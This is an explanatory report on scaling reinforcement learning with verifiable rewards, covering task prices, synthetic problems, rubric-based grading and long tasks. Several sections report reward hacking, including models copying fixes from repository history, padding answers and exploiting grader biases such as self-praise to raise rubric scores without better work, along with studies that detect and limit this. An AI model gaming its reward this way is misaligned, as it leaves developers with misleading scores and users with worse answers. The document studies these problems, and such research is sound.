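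The rule can't detect hacking. If a model never finds the bug itself but copies the fix from the repository's history in 5% of attempts, the task still appears ideally difficult. Difficulty alone also doesn't make a task useful. *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL* cites SWE-smith, a project in which a coding task's difficulty rating predicted whether a model could solve it but not how much the task helped in training.

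### What builders charge

Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly put the price of a task at $200 to $2,000, with rare software tasks at $20,000. The environment costs extra. Kourabi and Patel put the price of a simple copy of a website at about $20,000 and say OpenAI has bought hundreds of them. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees put a good copy of a complex product such as Slack at about $300,000. A buyer who wants exclusive use pays four or five times as much.

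One clone can support hundreds of tasks. With 200 tasks, a $20,000 clone adds $100 to the cost of each, and a $300,000 clone adds $1,500. For a larger set, the tasks become the main expense. Cheng and colleagues used 3,000 examples per domain in their transfer experiments. At $1,000 each, that many spreadsheet tasks would cost $3 million, plus $300,000 for a good clone. A frontier model may need a quite different number, but a few million dollars per domain seems a reasonable rough estimate when people have to build the tasks by hand.

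Demand is moving towards this sort of work. Barber and Denain found that coding was still a major source of orders and that office workflows were growing quickly, while one interviewee thought mathematics might be shrinking. At Scale AI, a large data supplier, reinforcement learning made up more than half of training work by early 2026, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier, according to its head of product for the field (Kantrowitz, 2026, *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*).

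### Do cheap tasks waste compute?

A few thousand dollars for one task sounds extravagant until one adds up the computing power that the task will use. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, do this for a future task whose attempts average 500,000 tokens. They value the tokens at $15 per million, the price that xAI charged customers for Grok 4, and assume 64 attempts:

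500,000 tokens × $15 per million × 64 attempts = $480

If the developer uses the task in five training runs, the compute costs $2,400 in total. They conclude that it makes little sense to save money by buying a $100 task if it then wastes $2,400 of compute. In August 2025 they predicted that AI companies would pay a few thousand dollars per task within about a year.

The three work at Mechanize, which sells environments, so their conclusion favors their business. Their inputs are also uncertain. Tasks at the time averaged about 100,000 tokens, and they assume another year of fivefold growth to reach 500,000. They attribute the 64 attempts to DeepSeek's R1, but Guo and colleagues report 16 per question for R1-Zero, and using that figure would reduce the total to $600. But a run that goes through its tasks several times would cost more than they assume.

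Ryan Greenblatt makes a looser estimate in Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025). He puts a long software attempt at $0.10 to $1 and guesses that training might take 100 to 1,000 attempts per task, or $10 to $1,000 in all. He seems to mean one training run, so the last column below applies Mechanize's five runs to his figures too:

| Estimate | Cost per attempt | Attempts per run | Compute per run | Five runs |
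|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | $7.50 | 64 | $480 | $2,400 |
| Redwood Research, low | $0.10 | 100 | $10 | $50 |
| Redwood Research, high | $1 | 1,000 | $1,000 | $5,000 |

Most of the disagreement is about the cost of one attempt. Part of it comes from the length of an attempt, since 100,000 tokens would cost $1.50 at Mechanize's price, close to the top of Greenblatt's range. Another part may come from using a retail price. 许's *SemiAnalysis最新对谈*, a Chinese report on a talk by the research firm SemiAnalysis, puts the leading companies' gross margin on selling model access to developers above 85%. If that applied to Grok 4, the $2,400 of compute would cost xAI less than $360 to provide. Mechanize's higher figure is right only if the company could otherwise have sold that computing power to customers.

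Greenblatt agrees that a company could reasonably spend as much on a task as on training with it, to within a factor of ten. The argument is convincing for a defective task, because a company that trains on it loses the compute as well as the purchase price. But a cheap task isn't necessarily defective: Zeng and colleagues' 400 programs generate problems at almost no cost, and those problems were still useful for training. Erdil and colleagues expected companies to move away from such tasks.

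Their price forecast has held up better, at least for software. According to 许, the best software engineering tasks now cost more than $10,000 each. That is the price at the top of the market, and there seems to be no published average to compare with the forecast.

### Tasks from existing software

The easiest tasks to check are those in which someone has already done the work. Kourabi and Patel describe how SWE-rebench, a collection of coding tasks, starts from 450,000 proposed code changes in public repositories. A program discards changes that weren't accepted, lack a clear description or don't include tests. A language model then writes installation instructions for each remaining project, and the software runs the tests before and after the change. It keeps a task only if at least one test fails before the change, all the failing tests pass after it, and nothing else breaks. That leaves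 21,336 tasks, about 5% of the original changes.

DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub to train its V3.2 model. Commissioning that many tasks at $200 to $2,000 each would have cost between $5 million and $49 million. But the supply of public code is limited, and Kourabi and Patel think companies are buying failed start-ups to get more code from their private repositories.

SWE-smith gets more tasks out of the same code by breaking it. It installs a working project, has a model or a program introduce bugs, and keeps the bugs that make a test fail. The original code is a known solution, so nobody has to check that one exists. *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL* describes the same approach for system administration, where a generator breaks a working web server and the server's own health check is used to grade the repair. Something similar should work for spreadsheets. A program could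 remove the pivot table from a finished workbook and ask the model to rebuild it, although someone would still have to write a prompt that a real user might give.

When a model invents both the task and the environment, there is no known solution to show that the task can be solved. Endless Terminals, a project that generates command-line tasks, has a frontier model attempt each task 16 times and keeps those it solves at least once. This removes about half of the tasks that run properly. The filter works well for training a small model. But a company training the strongest model has no stronger one to do the filtering, so it would discard valid tasks that are slightly too hard for its model along with the broken ones.

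### Problems that models write themselves

Röpke and colleagues studied whether a model can supply its own training problems. Their system, DéjàQ, starts with templates for school word problems and stores problems by setting, such as economics or the environment. The model rewrites the stored problems as it trains. In one original problem, a bank of fog takes 256 minutes to cover every 9 miles of a city 72 miles across, so covering the whole city takes 2,048 minutes. The model can move the story to a laboratory, add an irrelevant sentence about rooftops, or change the mathematics and work out a new answer. The system then estimates the new problem's learnability, p(1−p), where p is the model's success rate over repeated attempts. The new problem replaces the one stored for that setting if its score is higher.

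The team trained a 7-billion-weight model that had already been through post-training. The figures are percentages of problems solved:

| Test | Before training | Trained on the original templates | DéjàQ with all three kinds of rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word problems like the templates | 88.0 | 85.4 | 94.1 |
| With one extra clause | 77.4 | 63.4 | 83.7 |
| With two extra clauses | 62.6 | 51.6 | 65.5 |
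| MATH-500 (competition problems) | 68.0 | 62.6 | 69.6 |
| Unusual problems written by GPT-5 | 86.6 | 81.6 | 89.0 |

DéjàQ beat training on the templates by a wide margin, mostly because training on the templates made the model worse. DéjàQ scored about six points higher than the untrained model on the first two tests. Its gains on the last two, which differ most from the training problems, are within the margin of error.

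The rewritten problems were also often invalid. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, 44% were invalid when the untrained model applied all three kinds of rewriting, and 22% when it changed only the setting. After training, the rates were 37% and 36%, respectively.

At first, the learnability score helped filter out flawed problems, since the model rarely gave the "correct" answer to them. After training, the pattern reversed, and problems with high learnability were more likely to be invalid. Röpke and colleagues suspect that a stronger model finds it harder to write new problems that are both valid and challenging for itself, so flawed ones make up a larger share of the problems that still look learnable.

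One of their examples suggests how this could happen. In a rewritten fog problem, the fog starts at 64 miles per 256 minutes and slows "uniformly" to half that speed by the far side of the city. The stored answer is 384 minutes, which is right if the speed falls steadily over time. If it falls steadily with distance, the answer is about 399 minutes. A good model that chose each interpretation half the time would have a pass rate of 50%, so the ambiguity would give the problem the highest possible learnability.

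Röpke and colleagues propose training the model that writes problems along with the one that solves them. GenEnv, one of the systems in *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL*, does part of this by rewarding a model that generates environments when another model solves them about half the time. This makes the difficulty more suitable, but an ambiguous task could earn the same reward, so the generator still needs a separate check that its tasks are sound.

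### Money, labor or ideas?

The largest companies can afford far more tasks than they could easily check. Greenblatt calculates that $1 billion would buy 10 million environments at $100 each, 1 million at $1,000, or 100,000 at $10,000. At the $3.3 million estimated earlier for a spreadsheet domain, $1 billion would pay for about 300 domains. Barber and Denain cite a 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in a year. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) reports that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, $1 billion a year for environments would equal about 2.5% of its compute and infrastructure spending.

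Nobody seems to have published a reliable total for spending on environments alone. 许 reports that AI companies' data budgets will exceed $10 billion this year, but that figure apparently covers all the companies together and all kinds of data. PitchBook's estimate of at least $17 billion, quoted in *This doctor is training AI to do her job* (Gold, 2026), covers the whole business of experts training models. *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (EconoTimes, 2026) points out that ChinaTalk's figure of about half a billion dollars in American sales to Chinese developers is similarly broad.

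Much of this money pays for people's time. Mercor, which hires doctors, lawyers and other specialists to train models, took in $614 million in the first half of 2026 and pays about two thirds of its revenue to contractors, according to 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. At that share, a $1,000 task would pay for less than seven hours of expert work at $100 an hour. Those hours would have to cover writing the task and its solution, solving it independently, reading the trial attempts and fixing any errors.

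Barber and Denain's interviewees said the bottleneck was managing experts and checking their work, and that finding them wasn't especially hard. One founder said this bottleneck limited the company's revenue. Managers have to check, for example, that contractors aren't using a language model to do the job. Pressure to produce more can make quality harder to control. A contractor told bianet, for *Humans in the machine*, that a client had sharply cut the time allowed for each task and refused to pay for work that ran over, while the number of workers on the project tripled. Hers is only one account, but cutting time and adding people is likely to produce more tasks of lower quality.

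ChinaTalk's reporting also suggests that the scarce part is checking that environments work. Chinese developers reportedly buy the same environments as Anthropic and OpenAI because they know those work, so they don't have to find out which other products are faulty.

For a leading company, then, the limit on adding checkable domains is skilled labor, specifically for quality control. Money is a bigger constraint for smaller developers. New ideas could still reduce the labor each task needs, as SWE-smith did by starting from working code, and Greenblatt thinks better methods might improve environments more than bigger budgets would.

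Models may eventually take over much of the checking as well. In 2025 Greenblatt doubted that they would soon build good environments mostly on their own, and guessed that this might take about three years. Models have improved a great deal since then. In November 2026 ChinaTalk suggested that once an environment has been on the market for long enough, a developer might as well have GPT-6 Astra build one instead of buying it. ChinaTalk gave no measurements of how good such environments are. The DéjàQ results are a reason to want those measurements, although they come from a much smaller model.

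## Can RLVR be extended to work that no program can check?

A company can pay people to write graders for pivot tables and expense reports because those people can specify a correct result in advance. Much professional work can't be specified this way. Two good essays on the same question may reach opposite conclusions. A sound business strategy can fail for unforeseeable reasons, so even the outcome is weak evidence of how good the strategy was. Researchers have to judge which questions are worth a year's work and when to abandon an approach. Software tests don't measure how easily another programmer could change the code next year.

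People routinely judge work that no program can check, as when teachers mark essays or senior engineers review code. The main attempt to extend RLVR to such work similarly uses a model to grade each answer against a list of criteria, called a rubric. The resulting score is called a rubric reward.

### How a rubric reward works

First, an expert or a model writes criteria for one particular prompt and gives each a weight. A second model, the grader, then reads an answer and decides for each criterion whether the answer meets it. A program combines these verdicts into a single score:

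reward = total weight of the criteria met ÷ total weight of all criteria

From there, training works as in ordinary RLVR.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes a question about how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with severe acidosis should receive in the first four hours. Two rubric criteria, each with a weight of 5, require the answer to use the standard formula, which gives 780 units, and to recommend only about 150 units at first. A third, with a weight of 4, requires an explanation of why a partial correction is safer.

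Criteria are harder to write when the quality of an answer depends on judgment. Suppose a bakery chain asks whether to open a shop in a railway station, and two attempts produce these memos:

| Criterion | Weight | Short memo | Padded memo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a clear recommendation and a reason | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Estimates rent and sales | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| Names at least three risks | 3 | No | Yes |
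| Considers another site | 2 | No | Yes |
| Reward | | 9/14 = 0.64 | 14/14 = 1.00 |

The short memo correctly shows that the rent would exceed the profit and recommends against opening. The padded memo uses the monthly rent as the annual rent and recommends opening. It also has a page of risks that would apply to any shop and a sentence about another site. The chain would lose money by following the padded memo, but that memo gets full marks because the accuracy of the estimate is not one of the criteria.

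If six of eight attempts resemble the short memo and two resemble the padded one, each padded memo gets an advantage of +1.73, the same as a correct answer gets when two of eight answers to a mathematics problem are correct. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so the padded memos would get +1.73 even if they scored only 0.01 higher than the short ones.

The author could add a fifth criterion requiring correct figures, but a weight of 5 would only produce a tie, at 14/19 each. The author would have to foresee this kind of mistake and give the criterion a weight above 5.

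Partial credit is one advantage of rubrics over marking answers right or wrong. Even when no attempt in a group fully succeeds, some can still score higher than others, so fewer groups leave the model with nothing to learn from.

### Gains in medicine and science

Gunjal and her colleagues at Scale AI trained one 7-billion-weight model on about 20,000 medical prompts and another on about 20,000 science prompts. OpenAI models wrote the rubrics, with access to a reference answer for each prompt. GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, used the rubrics to grade the attempts. For comparison, they also trained a model on ratings from 1 to 10 that the same grader gave without a rubric.

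The best rubric method scored up to 31% higher than this baseline on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and up to 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. Both figures are relative improvements, not percentage points. In this method, the grader saw the whole rubric and gave a single rating out of ten, which replaced the weighted sum.

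GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench answers in this comparison, so a model that had learned to write answers that this grader scores highly would have done well on the test too. The gain on GPQA-Diamond is smaller but more convincing, because that test has an answer key.

In a further experiment, Gunjal and colleagues trained on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others:

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score (%) |
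|---|---|
| Rating without a rubric | 23.9 |
| Rating by comparison with a reference answer | 31.7 |
| Rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0 |
| Rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9 |
| Rubric that people wrote | 34.8 |

Access to a reference answer added 7.8 points to plain ratings and 3.9 points to rubrics. Rubrics may help less with open research questions, because these lack the good reference answers that medical questions often have.

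In another of the team's tests, removing the criteria that list particular mistakes to avoid made no difference to the score. The team suspects that models are bad at predicting which mistakes matter, a difficulty that the person who wrote the bakery rubric also had.

### How well models grade

*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a grader ranks a successful attempt at a task above a failed one, using Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks with known outcomes. Graders that output a single score gave both attempts the same score in 27% of comparisons. The paper's method instead averages all the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. If a model gives a 60% probability to a score of 15 and 40% to a score of 16, its grade is 15.4.

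This raised the share of pairs that Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked correctly from 73.1% to 77.5%. Combining grades for three separate criteria gave 78.3%. Guessing would give 50%, so the grader is useful, but it still gets more than one pair in five wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash is an older, fairly small model, and current models may do better.

With these finer scores as the training reward, an 8-billion-weight model learned competition mathematics about 1.1 times as efficiently. But mathematics has answer keys, and so do most of the tests that Kwok and colleagues used, because they needed known outcomes to tell whether the grader was right. Their results therefore can't show how well a model would rank two business strategies.

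### Whether a cheap grader is good enough

A grader that makes mistakes may still be good enough for training. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues tested this in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (September 2026), using prompts from medicine, law and finance. They screened 52 models as graders, chose 12, and used them to train Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion weights. Three expensive frontier models then graded the trained models' answers to new prompts.

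The table covers the harder HealthBench prompts. Agreement is the share of criteria on which the training grader gave the same verdict as a frontier model, averaged over the three frontier models. All figures are percentages.

| Grader in training | Agreement | 8B model's score | 4B model's score | 1.7B model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 16 | 15 | 8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 85 | 34 | 31 | 26 |
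| GPT oss 20B | 81 | 28 | 26 | 21 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 79 | 34 | 31 | 27 |
| Qwen3 8B | 77 | 8 | 9 | 6 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 65 | 29 | 22 | 19 |
| LFM2 24B | 52 | 21 | 12 | 3 |

Grading a thousand tasks costs about $0.45 with Gemma 4 26B and $133 with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the frontier graders. Across the three subjects, 8-billion-weight models trained with Gemma as the grader scored on average one point below those trained with the best grader for each subject. Training with Qwen3 Next 80B as the grader nearly doubled the largest model's score, even though Qwen disagreed with the frontier models on about a third of the criteria.

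The weakest graders harmed training. LFM2's verdicts were little better than chance, and the smallest model trained with it ended up giving answers about one token long. Qwen3 8B agreed with the frontier models more often than Qwen3 Next 80B did, but all three models trained with it finished below their starting scores, and Plesner and colleagues don't know why. A developer therefore can't choose a grader by its agreement rate alone.

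Training can still work when a grader makes many mistakes, as long as they are random. Suppose a grader gets each verdict wrong with probability e. A criterion that the answer meets then earns 1 − e of its weight on average, and one that it doesn't meet earns e. The difference is 1 − 2e, which is still 0.6 when a fifth of the verdicts are wrong, so the training signal is weaker but still favors the better answer. Plesner's team reports that in their earlier work, randomly reversing up to 20% of the results of programming tests lowered a model's score by only about one point.

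The calculation fails if the grader's mistakes follow a pattern. A grader that always gives credit for a confident tone rewards that tone in every group of attempts, and more training strengthens the tendency. Plesner's team didn't test for this. Their HealthBench runs lasted only about 100 steps, and they trained no model larger than 8 billion weights. They also used rubrics for the final scores, so those scores would not reveal a flaw that rubrics tend to miss. In the legal and financial runs, average answers grew from roughly 2,000 tokens to 4,900, close to the limit of 5,000. The added length may include both useful detail and padding.

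### When the score rises and the quality doesn't

The central objection to rubric rewards is that a model trained against an imperfect grader will eventually raise its score without doing better work. *RubricArmor* (2026) cites a 2023 study that found this with reward models trained on people's preferences. Training beyond a certain point lowered the score that a better reward model gave the model.

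In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) looked for the same effect with rubrics. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the grader. Every 25 steps, they asked three frontier models to check the criteria that the model had newly earned credit for. They counted a credit as wrong only if all three rejected it.

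| | GPT-4o-mini as grader | GPT-OSS-120B as grader |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong credits, medicine | rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Wrong credits, science | rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |
| HealthBench score after medical training | peaked at 29.3% at step 200, then fell | still rising at the end, at 31.6% |

With the weaker grader, the training score kept climbing after HealthBench performance had peaked. By step 450, the model had lost a quarter of its HealthBench gain. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise in wrongly awarded credit. The most common grading mistake was to accept an answer that met only one part of a two-part criterion.

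The stronger grader solved much of this problem but exposed another. Mahmoud and colleagues used the three frontier models to compare the trained model's medical answers with its answers from before training. The frontier models chose the new answers on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but chose the old answers on 78.4% when they didn't. They rated the new answers about one point higher for completeness on a seven-point scale, but 0.85 points lower for factual correctness and almost three points lower for conciseness.

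These rubrics had much the same flaw as the bakery one. About 90% of the weight was on criteria that reward an answer for including something, and less than 9% was on criteria that penalize mistakes or unwanted material. During training, answers grew longer and contained more false claims. The team can't be sure that the weighting caused this, because they didn't train a model on rubrics weighted differently. The judges were also models, with biases, but all three agreed on the direction of the change.

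Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, provide more direct evidence of the cause. They gave a grader a known bias, such as a bonus for answers that praise themselves. In six of eight experiments, the model learned to exploit the bias and its biased score kept rising, while its score without the bonus leveled off or fell. This usually happened sooner when good answers tended to have the favored feature, because training was already making that feature more common.

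These results don't contradict Plesner's. The Gemma graders are cheap, but they aren't necessarily weak. Plesner's HealthBench runs also ended after about half as many steps as Mahmoud's model took to peak, although a step may not involve the same amount of training in the two studies. A cheap grader that works well for 100 steps could still work badly if training continues for 1,000.

### Attempts to keep the score honest

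Mahmoud's team found that a stronger grader roughly halved the loss of overall quality. But it couldn't penalize faults that the rubric left out, so other researchers try to improve the rubric.

One approach is to revise the rubric during training. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) uses a second model to compare answers from the model being trained with answers from an earlier version of it. The second model lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into new criteria. For example, if the model being trained starts opening its answers with "The following advice is the most relevant", a new criterion could favor answers without such claims.

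Rezaei and colleagues report that changing rubrics brought improvements of up to 8% over fixed ones. Scale AI's *New Frontier of AI*, a talk at the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, also reports that changing rubrics did better than fixed ones written by people and reduced reward hacking among high-scoring answers. Its abstract gives no figures for this, and Scale AI sells training data and environments. The method also relies on a model to notice what has gone wrong, and that model may easily catch self-praise but miss a subtle error in a rent calculation.

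*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes leaving out a random selection of criteria at each step, so that the model can't keep tailoring its answers to the same list. This could weaken habits that exploit one criterion. It wouldn't help the short bakery memo, which wouldn't score higher than the padded one on any selection from those four criteria. *RubricArmor* instead describes finding and repairing defects in the rubric before training starts.

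A developer can also stop training before quality starts to fall. Mahmoud's team found a warning sign that needs no outside judges. They showed the model the rubric, collected its answers, and measured how likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. As long as this likelihood was rising, the model was still learning to meet the rubric's criteria. The likelihood peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the frontier models' scores. But those scores came from the same rubric, so a developer can't use this sign to tell whether the rubric is incomplete.

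Stopping early protects the model but limits how much computing power a developer can use productively. In the mathematics runs that Khatri's team measured, extra training near the ceiling achieved little. With a flawed rubric, extra training can make the model worse, so a company can't rely on a longer run for further progress.

### Research as a test

If current training works best where programs can check the results, frontier models should be much better at the engineering part of research than at deciding what to investigate or what the results show. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran a small test of this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting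 when a model that works with tables receives unfamiliar data.

An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 got each question, $3,000 for model use, additional computing power for experiments, and six days to write a paper. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agent's papers as they would conference submissions, and scored them 2 ("reject") and 1 ("strong reject") out of 6.

The agents handled the engineering well. They repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. The only bug that stopped them was in the software that ran the agents. Before the experiment, nine of eleven collaborators predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors.

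The agents' judgment was much weaker. Their first ideas resembled those of the original authors, but they rejected the most ambitious ones after small, inconclusive tests. The agent on the personas project had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, although they had correctly judged that their papers weren't good enough.

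Models also reviewed the drafts and raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. In about fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own review never recommended acceptance. The agents responded mostly by adding caveats and treated fundamental flaws much like minor ones.

Kirgis and colleagues note that if models can judge research better than they can do it, those judgments could serve as a reward and drive rapid progress. But both papers the models reviewed were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as accurate as one that recognizes quality. A useful next test would be whether model reviewers can tell good unpublished papers from bad ones. Even if they can, their reviews would have to stay accurate while a model is trained to get good reviews, and Mahmoud's results suggest that this is much harder.

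The results fit the idea that training has neglected judgment, but they don't prove it. The projects lasted for days, so the agents may have failed partly because they had little practice managing long projects. The study also covers only two questions, and the reviewers had their own preferred approaches and knew that an AI had written the papers. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome, but the team hasn't yet reported results for newer models such as Opus 5.

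### More domains or a new kind of problem?

Rubric rewards formally resemble ordinary RLVR. Gunjal's team points out that a mathematics problem with an answer key is a rubric with one criterion. The training step is the same for both. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, describes work in which combining the two kinds of reward did better than using either alone.

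With a reliable answer key, a higher score on new problems means that the model solves more of them, however long it has trained. Rubric scores can be trusted in this way only until the model starts to exploit the rubric's gaps, which happens sooner in some subjects than in others.

Classifying each domain separately therefore makes more sense than classifying rubric rewards as a whole. The bicarbonate question belongs with ordinary RLVR, since experts agree on most of what a good answer contains and can write it down. Choosing a research direction is a new kind of problem, because nobody can list in advance what would make the choice good. The bakery memo is somewhere in between. A program could check the arithmetic, and a rubric could cover some of the rest.

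To find out where a domain belongs, a developer could train for longer than seems necessary and regularly ask experts to compare answers from older and newer versions of the model, without showing them the rubric or which version wrote each answer. If the experts' preference for the newer answers keeps growing along with the score, more training is worthwhile. If their preference peaks while the score keeps rising, the developer needs a better grader or rubric first.

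In domains that pass this test, progress depends mainly on money and expert labor, as it does for spreadsheets. Rezaei's team, for example, used about 33,500 human-written criteria for just 1,864 science and mathematics prompts. In domains that fail, progress depends on research into grading, which is much harder to schedule. The gains in medicine came from questions with reference answers to build on, so they don't give much reason to expect rubrics to improve strategy and research judgment at the same pace.

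## Can RLVR be extended to tasks that last days, and to learning after release?

Suppose a company wants a model to move its billing software to a new database. A program can check the result by running last year's orders through the new system and comparing the invoices with the old ones, so nobody has to write a rubric. But the job takes the model more than a day, and the check gives no result until it is finished. Researchers call feedback this infrequent a sparse reward.

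The table shows how time, feedback and cost change as the length of an attempt grows from 10,000 tokens to 100 million. The first figure is the low end of Lambert's estimate for training in mid-2025, and the second is the high end of his estimate for the next generation of tasks. The calculations assume a writing speed of 100 tokens a second and Mechanize's price of $15 per million tokens.

| Tokens per attempt | Time per attempt | Most information per million tokens | Cost of 64 attempts |
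|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2 minutes | 100 bits | $9.60 |
| 50,000 | 8 minutes | 20 bits | $48 |
| 1 million | 3 hours | 1 bit | $960 |
| 10 million | 28 hours | 0.1 bits | $9,600 |
| 100 million | 12 days | 0.01 bits | $96,000 |

The third column depends on how much a model can learn from one pass-or-fail result. The most it can carry is 1 bit, the information in one toss of a fair coin, and it carries that much only if the model passes half the time. For a pass rate p, the formula is:

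information = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

At a pass rate of 10% this gives 0.47 bits, and at 2% it gives 0.14. Dwarkesh Podcast's *bits per sample* compares this with pretraining, where the model sees the right answer and gains −log₂ p bits, with p being the pass rate. At 2% that is 5.6 bits, or 40 times as much. A long, hard task therefore gives very little feedback for the money spent on it.

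Length also makes it harder to tell which actions mattered. Suppose the model misreads a date format in the second hour of the billing job and does everything else well. The invoices don't match, so standard GRPO penalizes all ten million tokens equally. To identify the misread date format as the mistake, the attempt would have to be compared with many others, and at this length each attempt costs $150.

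### One bit per million tokens

Ord applied this reasoning to frontier models in Oxford Martin AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). Picking one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 16 bits, so a model can learn at most that much from each token in pretraining. Late in pretraining the model can predict much of the text, but Ord estimates that each token still adds about 3 bits. As a rough check, he assumes GPT-4 has about a trillion weights and 10 trillion training tokens. At 30 bits per weight, it could store 3 bits per training token.

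METR, an organization that tests AI models, measures the length of tasks that models can complete. OpenAI's o3 succeeded half the time on METR tasks that take people about an hour and a half, and Ord guesses that each attempt took around a million output tokens. Reinforcement learning on such tasks would yield at most 1 bit of information per attempt, while pretraining on the same number of tokens would yield about 3 million bits.

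Ord's figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and actual learning may fall far below them in either kind of training. Partial credit would raise the limit for reinforcement learning, although he doubts a model could extract more than a few useful bits from it. He also points out that much of the information in pretraining is nearly worthless, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board.

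To explain why reinforcement learning had nonetheless worked so well, Ord hypothesizes that it makes models very good at what they train on and adds little elsewhere. DeepMind's early game-playing systems became superhuman at individual Atari games, but training on one game usually interfered with learning another. Ord expects the makers of newly released models to be surprised by abilities they didn't train for less often than they were with GPT-3 and GPT-4.

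The transfer experiments fit that prediction, since training in one interactive environment barely helped in others. But transfer may be poor because rewarding a model for shopping well does not train it for anything else, however many bits the reward carries. If so, short tasks will produce narrow skills too, and developers can broaden those skills only by training on more kinds of task.

### Why a few bits can be enough

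*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an essay whose author initially agreed with Ord, notes that reinforcement learning often improves a model noticeably within ten steps, which pretraining almost never does. If information per token were decisive, fine-tuning a model on its own successful attempts should work much better than reinforcement learning, because the model learns from every token. In practice, this fine-tuning works worse, as Yuan's and Abdulsalam's teams also found.

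According to the essay, this is because most of the information in text has nothing to do with the task. A model that imitates a successful billing migration learns the wording of the comments and the names of temporary files along with the decisions that made it succeed. The reward carries only one bit, but that bit records whether the migration succeeded.

In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) tested how small a useful change to a model can be. They froze all 7.6 billion weights of a Qwen2.5 model and trained a few new parameters that shift those weights along directions fixed in advance. Training 13 parameters (26 bytes) with GRPO raised the model's average on six mathematics tests from 40.3 to 50.1. Training 196 raised it to 53.2, and training all the weights raised it to 55.2.

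Fine-tuning on worked solutions required training far more numbers than reinforcement learning did. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the model with 13 trained numbers scored 91% after reinforcement learning and 83% after fine-tuning. With 120 numbers, it scored 95% and 84%. Morris and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning has to store the irrelevant details of the solutions along with the useful parts.

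They also note that Qwen models may have seen similar problems in pretraining. If so, these results would be a good example of how a few bits can suffice when a model can nearly do the task already. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* accepts that requirement, and argues that reinforcement learning can change a model only slightly, though very precisely.

The reply to Ord suggests that a model that completes one billing migration in ten may need only a small adjustment to become reliable. But finding even a small adjustment takes many attempts. Morris's GSM8K runs used about 90,000 attempts (7,500 problems, four attempts at each, three times over) to set 13 numbers. At $150 per attempt, the same number of day-long attempts would cost $13.5 million. A leading company could pay that for an important skill, but it would also need thousands of different migrations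 to train on.

### Lambert's case for and against

In the mid-2025 Interconnects post, Lambert based the optimistic case on results in mathematics and code. Many researchers had expected progress there to depend on process reward models, which rate the intermediate steps of a solution, but rewarding only the final result worked better. The same could happen with sequences of millions of tokens if developers built the infrastructure and tried.

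That infrastructure would have to let the model train on attempts begun by earlier versions of it. If the developer updates the weights every ten minutes, a 28-hour attempt ends 168 updates after it began. In Lambert's optimistic scenario, the model trains on each attempt as it comes in, however outdated the version that began it, so that processors aren't left idle. The processors could then be spread across several data centers, since those that generate attempts would need new weights only occasionally.

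Language models seem to learn poorly from outdated attempts. According to *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency*, even moderately outdated attempts can make training stall or collapse, whereas older game-playing systems could learn from stored games of any age. The essay suggests that pretraining has tuned a language model's weights so finely that almost any systematic error makes them worse. Slightly outdated data is acceptable, though. Kourabi and Patel report that swapping in new weights partway through an attempt, as PipelineRL does, can double the number of updates in a given time. Nobody seems to have shown that this works when an attempt spans 168 updates.

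Lambert's pessimistic case is mostly that long tasks allow too few attempts. In mathematics and code, models see many similar problems many times, and in robotics and games, researchers build simulators so that thousands of copies can practice at once. Both become harder to arrange as tasks get longer and closer to real life. He saw the field drifting towards the problems of complex robotics, where the best systems don't learn whole tasks from start to finish by reinforcement learning. He also worried about reward hacking, since a model could take a shortcut unnoticed at many points in an attempt with millions of intermediate tokens.

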